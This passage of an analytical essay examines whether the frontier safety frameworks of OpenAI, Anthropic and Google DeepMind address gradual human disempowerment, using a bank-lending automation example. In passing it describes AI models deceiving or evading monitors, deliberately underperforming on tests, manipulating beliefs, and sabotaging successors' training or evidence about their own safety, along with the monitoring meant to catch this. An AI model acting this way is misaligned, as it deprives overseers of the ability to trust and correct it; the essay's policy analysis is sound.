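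Measurability is the hardest criterion to meet. OpenAI wants capability evaluations, meaning tests of a model, whose results closely track the potential for harm. The connection is close in biology, because a model that is better at troubleshooting laboratory work gives more help to a would-be attacker almost anywhere. It is loose for disempowerment, because the same model could replace most loan officers in one country and hardly any in another, where the law requires a person to sign each decision. The measures that Moon and Boudreaux propose, such as who belongs to a decisive coalition and how often officials override a recommendation, would track the problem better, but they describe an organisation and cannot be obtained by testing a model.

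A generous reading of "potential for the severe harm" could cover job displacement, because a model that can do nearly any office job has more potential to displace people than one that can't. On this reading, a broad test of working ability would meet the criterion, though it would still reveal little about how much displacement was under way.

Absolute disempowerment would easily count as severe harm. Relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable, is harder to classify because nobody need die and it is unclear whether anyone suffers economic damage. If a country pays $10 trillion a year in wages and AI lets firms cut that bill by 5%, workers lose $500 billion a year. That is well above OpenAI's threshold, but the firms and their customers gain about as much. OpenAI does not say whether "damage" means a loss to some people or a loss to the economy as a whole. Hemenway Falk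 and Tsoukalas model a kind of over-automation that leaves the firms' owners worse off too, which could count as damage under either definition if it were large enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) counted existential risk among catastrophic risks, but the 2025 version defines severe harm only in terms of deaths, injuries and economic damage. A permanent loss of human influence that left everyone alive and well fed would fit the older wording better.

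A company can also narrow its focus according to how a harm occurs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, sets much lower figures of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses. But these figures apply to harm "arising from a single incident" to which a model materially contributes. The definition is not exhaustive, so it doesn't strictly rule out slower harms, but the loan example involves no such incident, and the document has no comparable figure for a loss spread over years.

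Gradual disempowerment fits the "net new" criterion better. Banks used software to score applicants long before 2021, so a single automated loan decision would not qualify. Replacing people across the economy, culture and the state would qualify, because no tool available in 2021 could have brought it about. OpenAI's explanation of the criterion mentions scale and cost, which suit this case, but it also mentions a "threat actor" behind the outcome, and gradual disempowerment has none.

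The remaining criterion requires a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable, so a gradual harm can still qualify. A permanent loss of human influence would be irremediable almost by definition. OpenAI applies the test to an outcome "once realized", so the loss could qualify even if people could still reverse the process today, just as a pandemic can qualify even though it is preventable until it starts. But gradual disempowerment meets the criterion only if the loss is permanent, which is among the least certain parts of the thesis. A deep loss that took thirty years to repair would fail the test because it would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

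A risk must meet all five criteria, so a strict reading excludes gradual disempowerment, which fails on measurability. Its comfortable form probably fails on severity as well. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision, saying that it did not fit the criteria either.

Even if OpenAI added the category, its safeguards would do little, because the framework focuses mainly on malicious users and on misaligned models that cause harm on their own. The bank in the example is a trustworthy customer making lawful requests, so safeguards against malicious users would not stop it. To guard against a misaligned model, OpenAI would want evidence that the system follows instructions, does not deceive, and cannot act beyond its permissions. A well-behaved loan model meets all of these conditions, which is why banks will delegate more to it.

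The Safety Advisory Group does consider other companies' models at one point in the assessment. When it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from those that have crossed a threshold. Comparing a model with this baseline makes sense for a weapon, where the question is whether one more model makes an attack more likely. But most of a structural harm is in the baseline, so the developer of the fortieth model would find that 49 of the 50 points were already there and conclude that its own contribution was small.

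OpenAI's framework includes Research Categories for dangers that don't meet its five criteria. In 2025 OpenAI listed five of these categories, including a model's ability to work for long periods without direction and its ability to deliberately underperform on tests. A Research Category needs only the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing the threat model, improving the measurements, and publishing summaries where feasible. The ability to replace people at work could arguably join the list without any change to the criteria, but this would commit OpenAI only to studying the problem, not to holding back a model.

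### Where OpenAI's revision is heading

After the Hugging Face breach and the first results on Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the framework because it needed a broader approach. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by the start of December, and the 2025 levels still seem to be in use. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had rated the new model, which finds and exploits security flaws, Critical under its framework, up from High for the previous cyber model.

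OpenAI seems to use "broader" to mean that safeguards should cover more of a model's life, starting in training. In August it described stronger isolation for the computers on which models run code, and detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, went further, proposing that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company said it was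 working on a framework to codify these practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's safety process as of November. A model passes through research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before each new stage. Staff judge whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access at each stage. Access means the tools, networks and systems the model can reach, not how many banks or ministries have come to depend on it.

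These substantial changes may do much to prevent another breach, but they all concern what one model might do. If the successor takes the same approach, the forty loan models would still pass.

### The criticism in print

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the underlying point about structure in 2019, before any framework existed. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) used a version of it to criticize the frameworks in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper was published two months before OpenAI revised its framework, so the criticism was directed at OpenAI's 2023 version and the 2024 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

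The paper's November 2024 draft defined intolerable risks only by dangerous capabilities that malicious people might use, much as the companies did. The paper took a broader view after participants in a workshop that December, from universities, industry, civil society and government, argued convincingly that this definition was too narrow. A draft of the EU's code of practice also supported a broader definition. The final paper argues that the most probable insidious risks will come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical domains. Its examples are unmitigated workplace automation, and algorithmic discrimination on a scale that causes widespread economic losses and deepens inequality.

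Raman and colleagues think that focusing on the misuse of advanced, sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from existing hazards and neglects what happens when people combine frontier models with smaller specialised tools. For example, a bank might use a frontier model to read an application and its own scoring program to decide on it, and no developer's framework would cover the program. They add that sorting risks by capability leaves out long-term effects such as the deterioration of democratic norms, and so lets the industry avoid responsibility for them.

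Yet they don't want to abandon thresholds. They define intolerable risk broadly enough to include inequality, unwelcome changes to values and social norms, and unintended consequences that arise from a chain of events. Their list of risks includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They urge developers to evaluate how models interact as well as what each can do, to supplement numbers with qualitative assessments of impact, and to adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for better ones.

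The paper therefore strongly supports the claim that current frameworks are incomplete, but gives weaker support to the claim that thresholds are the wrong kind of tool. Its central concerns, which include discrimination and misinformation, also differ somewhat from gradual disempowerment. An auditor could find what is wrong with a discriminatory loan system, whereas in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every system might pass the audit. Raman and colleagues concede that developers could not manage cumulative effects alone. They call for commitments from everyone involved in AI, close monitoring, and a willingness not to treat technology as the first answer when designing access to critical services.

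### What developers cannot detect and what they do not check

Critics often conflate the claim that developers cannot detect structural harm with the claim that they do not check for it. The two problems have different remedies, because developers who merely don't check could start checking.

Before release, a developer cannot test how many banks will buy a model or whether they will keep a person in charge of decisions. After release, it has records of who its customers are and some idea of what they do. OpenAI already monitors use to catch people who are trying to cause severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists market analyses, outside research and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments. It also says that many risks from manipulation are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

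OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement depend partly on how a model affects research in practice. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the speed of progress a lagging indicator because it becomes visible only after the model is in use. A model reaches the High threshold when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Test scores alone cannot establish the speed-up or the High-level impact, so someone has to examine how an organisation's work has changed since its staff began using AI.

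This is an exception to the premise that frameworks respond only to tests of a single model. If OpenAI can set a threshold for how much AI has changed its own research, it could in principle set one for how much AI has changed lending. The lending threshold would be harder to apply, because OpenAI can observe its own laboratories and slow them down but can't do either with banks. Many banks will use another developer's model, and those that use OpenAI's may have good privacy or legal reasons not to let it study their decisions.

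The limitation is therefore only partly a matter of developers' choice. In the loan example, a developer could estimate its own eight points, though developers have generally not committed to doing so. It could not estimate the other thirty-two without its rivals' data, which a banking regulator could get by asking the banks.

### A threshold for what makes replacement possible

Another reply is that replacing people requires capable models. Banks, for example, can't delegate loan decisions to a system that misreads half the applications. A capability threshold might therefore detect this precondition for gradual disempowerment, even if it could not measure the disempowerment itself.

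This reply also casts doubt on the premise that no release is decisive. The example assumed forty equal steps, but thirty-nine of the releases might change nothing while one takes the share from 10% to 50% because it is the first model that banks trust to work alone. A good test of general working ability could have identified that model. The premise therefore depends on how often adoption jumps like this, which is an empirical question.

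OpenAI's leaders have recently proposed something close to a general threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want common standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level, and the limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. This argument is closer to the structural concern than anything in the 2025 framework, because it allows for danger from a model that behaves as intended.

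The proposed measure is less helpful. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which are likely to matter a good deal for whether a model can do someone's job. The criteria for passing the first level would also centre on whether people can monitor the models. Monitoring would help against a system that hides its actions, but a fully transparent loan model could still replace the loan officer.

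Any threshold of this kind would be hard to set, because AI becomes able to replace people in different jobs at different times. In the loan example, AI was already deciding one case in ten when the two years began, so the models had met the precondition for that task before the first release. For nursing or plumbing, they might be far from meeting it. A single threshold would therefore come too late for some jobs and too early for others. Once models had passed it, they would also stay past it whether banks delegated 10% of their decisions or 90%.

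It is also unclear what a developer should do when its model reaches such a threshold. A safeguard against biological weapons can look for the rare dangerous request and block it without affecting other users. When people delegate ordinary work to AI, the requests that add to the problem are the ones customers pay for. A developer could refuse them only by withdrawing the product or restricting whole uses, such as final decisions on loans, and a rival would probably take the business.

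But the response to a threshold can extend beyond the company. In OpenAI's framework, the guidelines for a model that reaches Critical in biology include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and those for High in cybersecurity include contributing to better policies and tools for defence. If a model crossed a threshold for general working ability, the developer could similarly notify governments, publish what it knows about which decisions its customers are delegating, and let outside researchers study the effects before release. Governments would then know that large-scale replacement had become technically possible, and banking, health and employment regulators could start measuring how much of it was happening.

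## The view that frameworks already reach structural risks or could be extended

Some defenders of safety frameworks accept that current versions miss much structural harm, but think developers can fix this. Their best evidence is that developers have begun to write clauses that depend on how heavily people rely on AI, how fast research is moving, or how much risk the industry as a whole creates. In November 2026, one of these clauses led Anthropic to declare a threshold met.

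### What Anthropic counts as a catastrophe

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It relies on the plain meaning of these words and sets no minimum for deaths or economic damage. The collapse of elected government across much of the world could therefore qualify even without the casualties or economic damage that OpenAI's definition requires. Gradual disempowerment in which people remain comfortable might still fall outside Anthropic's definition, because a world that ran smoothly without human influence could be very stable.

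The definition sets the scope of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the public assessments of its models that it promises every three to six months, but does not trigger any safeguard. In each report Anthropic must explain how it chose which threats to assess, and must include at least the four for which it has thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Anthropic could add gradual disempowerment to the list without changing the definition, but it is not required to. It handles some other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, to keep the framework focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

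### Systems that people rely on

Anthropic's table lists each threshold as a "Capability or usage threshold", and the sabotage threshold depends on both. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model might therefore be below the threshold as a chatbot and above it once a company lets it write and approve most of the company's code.

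Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Later it may apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings. A developer whose systems cross the threshold should make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage. The argument might rest on tight permissions, monitoring, and evidence that the systems have no tendency to deceive.

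Some of these precautions could preserve human influence as a side effect. A ministry that required officials to review an AI system's changes would have to keep officials who understood the work. But a developer could also make the argument successfully while delegation continued, as with the well-behaved loan model.

Anthropic's own use of the threshold reflects this emphasis. In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers whether its models have hidden abilities or misaligned aims. It argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from customers' use. That may well be right about sabotage, but the erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe would come mostly from customers' use.

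### The pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to measuring a change in an institution. It covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates this capability only in AI research, partly because the effects there are easier to assess.

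Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. To illustrate a doubling, it imagines a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

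The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much AI help and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold by this measure of pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through three versions of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its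 newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic acted on a trend and a forecast, and did not name any model that had crossed the threshold. Like OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement, this is an exception to the critics' premise that frameworks rely on tests of single models.

The threshold was much harder to apply than a test of laboratory knowledge, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking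 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR also spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research more broadly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 falls well inside that interval, so deciding whether it has been crossed leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing its forecasts for future models.

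At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It also aimed for its own staff and tools to find jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a version of that goal for biological weapons on 6 October. In the November filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

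At the end of that month, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to meet a higher standard and that no incident had prompted the delay.

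These steps mainly protect against theft, malicious insiders and misaligned models. Anthropic also warned investors of a more structural danger, that as Claude takes over more of the company's work, people may find some of its processes difficult to understand and control. The logging plan comes closest to addressing this danger. AI would search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, which could help people see more of what happens but would also delegate part of the oversight to AI.

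Steady change would not meet the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It reasoned that a slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, so progress would not necessarily accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold about runaway self-improvement, but human influence could erode without any acceleration, for example if banks handed over one more percentage point of their decisions to AI after each release.

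### The industry's total risk

Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports partly address the problem of the fortieth loan model, whose developer could dismiss its own contribution as small. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Each report also covers all of Anthropic's released models together, so it would combine eight small contributions into one.

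Anthropic must meet stricter requirements if it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

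So the developer of the fortieth loan model could still report that it had added one percentage point, but it would also have to discuss the other 49. This requirement would apply only if the developer had chosen to treat automated lending as a catastrophic threat and had judged the total risk to be high. The developer would also have to rely on what it knew about its rivals, which have no duty to share their figures.

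Anthropic would give an explanation and could still release the model. The company's first policy was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Still, a public statement that the total had become dangerous would give regulators and voters something to act on, and most frameworks do not require one.

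### Manipulation and loss of control

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both address a threat to how people form opinions. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts the company has identified. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, classifies manipulation as misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

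Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory" in March, when it described how it studies manipulation. Researchers record volunteers' attitudes and randomly assign the volunteers to a baseline without AI or to one of two conditions in which an AI model steers them, explicitly or not. Afterward, the researchers measure the volunteers' attitudes again and observe their behavior. They assess both how effectively a model manipulates people and how likely it is to try.

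The baseline without AI is useful for structural risk, because a manipulative model would not seem harmless just because rivals had already released similar ones. But an experiment of this kind can miss small effects that matter at scale. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users shifts their opinion on a political question by half a percentage point. That is a net change of 500,000 people, which could decide a close election. If opinion were evenly split beforehand, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the shift. Even if they detected it, it might not count as a "substantial" change.

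The threshold also covers only misuse, so it would miss the gradual loss of human influence over culture that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without a manipulator.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 defines harmful manipulation more politically, including election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. This is the clearest reference to an institution in OpenAI's two frameworks, but no particular test result would trigger a response. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and estimates the severity and probability of harm only for its other three categories: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It relies mostly on monitoring after release, which might catch an organised campaign but probably not a gradual shift in which most citizens came to get their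 political information from a few AI systems.

OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is different from gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's tiers for this risk depend on how well a model works alone and how well it can deceive or evade monitoring. At the highest tier, the model outperforms the top experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from its monitors. A bank that could switch off its loan system at any moment would not have lost control in this sense, even if it no longer employed anyone who could do the work.

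OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It sees no need for an update if their capabilities have not materially changed, so steadily growing customer reliance would not require one at that point. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI also promises an update when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of how people use the model. That commitment could cover growing reliance, but only if OpenAI counted the result as a severe harm.

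### Four ways to extend the frameworks

Developers could build on these clauses. The table shows four possible extensions, which a company could adopt separately or together.

| Extension | What would be measured | Who has the data | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of reliance | How many decisions people still review, how often they override AI, and how long they could work without it | Mainly customers, and the developer for its own staff | Customers must have a tested fallback before the system gets more authority |
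| Limits tied to scale | A model's users, or its share of the decisions in one sector | The developer, if customers use the model on its servers | A new assessment at each level, or a cap |
| Pooled reporting | The total for all developers in each sector | Each developer has one part | An independent body publishes the total, and all developers respond when it reaches an agreed level |
| Thresholds set on outcomes | Changes in society, such as the share of loans decided without a person | Regulators, statistical agencies and researchers | Developers restrict some uses, fund research or notify governments |

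#### Indicators of reliance

Moon and Boudreaux have suggested warning signs of reliance, and Anthropic's sabotage threshold includes reliance among its conditions. A structural version of that threshold could drop the condition about deception and instead test whether people could take the work back. A developer might require its largest customers to switch the system off for a few days each year and check that their staff could keep essential services going. If a customer's staff couldn't, the developer would not give the system more authority until the customer had fixed the problem.

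A sensible indicator of reliance would measure whether people could cope without the system rather than how much they used it. Critics could object that every useful tool creates reliance, and nobody wants power companies to discourage hospitals from using electricity. But hospitals also prepare for outages by keeping generators and testing them.

Getting access to customers' records is harder. Developers may see how much a bank uses a model without knowing whether anyone reviews its answers. They could start with their own offices, where they have all the records. METR has already asked Anthropic's staff about their use of AI, and The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive. People often misjudge their own productivity, so this is weak evidence about output. Developers would learn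 more about dependence by asking staff which projects would stop if the model were unavailable for a week.

#### Limits tied to the scale of deployment

As the manipulation example shows, a small effect can matter if enough people experience it, but capability thresholds do not depend on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives platforms extra duties when they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, including assessing their effects on elections and public debate. An AI developer could similarly commit to studying a model's social effects each time its number of users grew tenfold. The developer would know how many people use a model on its own servers, but not how many use one whose weights anyone can download.

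A strict cap might send customers to other developers. If each of the five developers in the loan example had stopped at five percentage points instead of eight, the total would have been 35%. Three new developers adding five points each would bring it back to 50%.

A requirement to reassess would be less vulnerable than a cap, because it would cost the developer less and give customers less reason to leave. A better argument for limiting any one model's share is also available, which is that the same mistake can affect many people at once. If a single model decides 40% of a country's loans, an error can affect 40% of applicants, and someone it wrongly rejects may be rejected by several banks. Spreading decisions among different models would reduce that danger even if total delegation stayed the same.

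#### Reporting pooled across developers

Only a combined total would show how far delegation had gone. Companies may fear that sharing sales figures would expose trade secrets or break competition law, which restricts what rivals can tell one another. Both concerns are serious, especially because Anthropic has already withheld some of METR's findings to protect information that could help rivals.

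But a total can be much less sensitive than the figures behind it. Suppose five developers want to know how many loan decisions their models make together. The first adds a large secret number to its own figure and passes the sum to the second. Each of the others adds its figure and passes the new sum on, until it returns to the first developer, which subtracts its secret number and announces the total. No developer learns another's figure unless two of them cooperate to work it out. Airlines in the United States already share safety data through a programme run by an independent non-profit, although the aviation regulator oversees it.

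An independent body would still have to check that developers reported honestly. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers, and it suggests that standards bodies and auditors could begin with voluntary reviews. METR's access to Anthropic shows that such a reviewer can examine confidential data and publish a critical opinion, but not that several rivals would accept the same reviewer. The total would also be too low if a large developer refused to take part, and its managers might have the most to gain from refusing.

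#### Thresholds set on outcomes

The most direct extension of the frameworks would make developers respond to changes in society. They might agree on steps to take when AI decides a quarter of a country's loans without human review, or when workers' share of national income falls below a certain level. Anthropic's measure of research pace and OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement already use outcomes, but only for AI research.

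Outcomes become visible late. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that much of its evidence on acceleration came from lagging indicators. It therefore allows itself to declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, before observing one. A lending regulator could also act on a forecast, for instance if banks had already signed contracts that would take the automated share past the limit. However, outsiders find a forecast harder to check, as they did with Anthropic's.

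It is also hard to tell how far AI caused an outcome. If workers' share of national income fell from 60% to 55% over five years, part of the fall might be due to trade, tax changes or the growing power of large firms. Other changes might also raise wages and hide AI's effect for a time. Anthropic faced this kind of difficulty with its research threshold and responded by requiring only that AI's role be plausible.

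That standard would cause false alarms if it could halt a product, but it would be reasonable for less drastic responses. A developer could publish its usage data when there was a plausible link to AI, fund independent research if the trend continued, and restrict particular uses only on stronger evidence. Google already has a model for such graded responses. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in September that the company had added tracked tiers below its thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two levels in the weapons category separately. A lower tier lets a company start measuring a problem before it knows which safeguard would solve it.

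Developers could adopt much of this voluntarily, but the most useful totals depend on rivals, customers and public agencies. Amodei (2026) turned to legislation for similar reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company), limits on recursive self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development. In Mathur's summary, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model. Legislators could add reliance to that list. A slower pace would also give banks and ministries more time to notice what they were handing over.

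## The view that structural risks are the job of governments

Amodei looks to legislation partly because no developer can slow its rivals or collect their figures. Some people go further and argue that developers should leave structural risks out of their frameworks. They think employment, elections and the balance of power in a society are public matters that a company's safety policy shouldn't settle. They make four independent arguments, about a company's mandate, its tools, its reach and the force of the framework itself.

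### Legitimacy

Voters have not given AI companies the authority to decide how many people a country's banks should employ. Suppose the five developers in the loan example agreed to refuse service to any bank that let AI decide more than a quarter of its loans. Loans might become slower or more expensive, and borrowers could not vote the developers out. If a parliament passed the same limit, its members would have to defend it at the next election.

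Amodei has defended the principle behind this argument, though in a different dispute. In November 2026 Axios cited sources saying that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some human decisions. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his denial. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it decides faster or better than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He applied this to government by AI and said he had also warned against AI laboratories usurping power. A laboratory that made labour policy through its terms of service would face the same objection, however good the policy was.

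But developers already make choices that affect employment, and nobody voted on those either. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that a legitimate process would start by asking whether to build machines that replace people at all. Companies have settled that question themselves and consult the public only on details. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but companies decide whether and how to use such advice.

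This objection shows that a developer is not neutral when it stays out of public questions, because selling a loan model to every bank affects jobs as surely as restricting its sale would. But it goes too far if it means that every labour-saving machine needs a referendum, since the makers of looms and tractors changed how millions of people worked without one.

The argument from legitimacy is therefore a strong objection to developers making decisions on the public's behalf, but a much weaker objection to developers telling the public what is happening. For example, a developer that publishes how many loan decisions its customers delegate to AI takes no power away from a parliament. Amodei told CBS in September that he would favour "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democratically elected governments, but expected it to take years. Developers could publish usage figures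 in the meantime.

### Competence

Governments also have better tools than companies do. They can tax automation, pay unemployment benefit, break up a dominant firm or require a person to sign each decision. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, only a tax on automated tasks removed the excess automation, and no company can tax its rivals.

A government can also weigh gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose AI lending saves borrowers $300 million a year and costs loan officers $200 million in wages. A government could tax part of the gain to support the officers, whereas a developer could only sell the model or refuse to. The developer's safety staff may be experts on dangerous chemistry, but that gives them no special insight into regional labour markets.

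But governments need information and time to use their tools, and developers control much of both. A labour ministry can learn from surveys that people have lost their jobs, but the surveys rarely show which decisions AI has taken over. A developer can see within days that banks have doubled their use of its model. Developers also decide how quickly new models come out. If they release forty in two years, about thirty will come out while a legislature spends eighteen months passing a law.

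Developers also help write the rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reported that it was working with lawmakers and other companies on Florida and California laws about content provenance, meaning records of where an image or recording came from. Developers' expertise may improve such laws, but a company that helps shape them cannot easily claim that the issues they address are outside its role.

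A deeper objection is that governments may lose their reason to use these tools for citizens' benefit. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and used to advise the White House on AI, argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that political power has always rested on the cooperation of large numbers of people. Rulers needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and taxpayers to fund them. If autonomous systems can enforce orders and data centres can supply the revenue, a state may no longer need to bargain with its people, and citizens could lose their influence even if they still vote.

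Kulveit and colleagues reason in much the same way, and the caveat about oil states such as Norway applies here too. Even if Ball is right, his argument is mainly a reason for governments to act while they still need their citizens. It is not a reason to hand the task to companies, which depend on ordinary citizens even less than governments do.

### Control

As the loan example showed, a developer that held back all its models would lower the total little, if at all. People who make the argument from control conclude that holding this developer responsible for the total would mean blaming it for other companies' conduct. Anthropic reasons similarly when it separates its own commitments from what it recommends for the whole industry.

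But a company can share responsibility for an outcome it cannot determine. Each of the five developers accounts for eight of the forty points by which the share rose, and a fifth of the increase is not negligible.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, proposes stable divisions of responsibility that reflect how much each actor controls models, interfaces, permissions and applications, what information it has, and how well it can respond. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, and the report's contributors include researchers from China and Europe and staff of Chinese technology companies.

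In lending, this approach would give each party a different job. The developer controls the product's default settings, so it could require loan officers to record a reason before accepting a recommendation. The bank decides how many officers to keep and what authority they have. The regulator can set minimum standards for every bank, so that careful banks do not lose customers to careless ones. Air became cleaner in a similar way. No single party controlled air quality, but carmakers fitted catalytic converters, refiners removed lead from petrol and cities restricted traffic.

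Dividing responsibility in this way also lets each of the three parties blame the other two, so somebody has to check that all of them do their part. That will usually be a government, since neither the developer nor the bank can inspect the other. The argument from control is therefore a good reason for public oversight but not for developers to do nothing.

### Focus and the removal of persuasion

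The argument from focus is that a company will commit to delaying a profitable product only for a few harms that it can define and that almost everyone agrees are intolerable. If its framework also covered unemployment, inequality and the quality of public debate, staff would have to block releases over disputed forecasts or get used to overruling their own alarms, which might make it easier to overrule an alarm about biological weapons.

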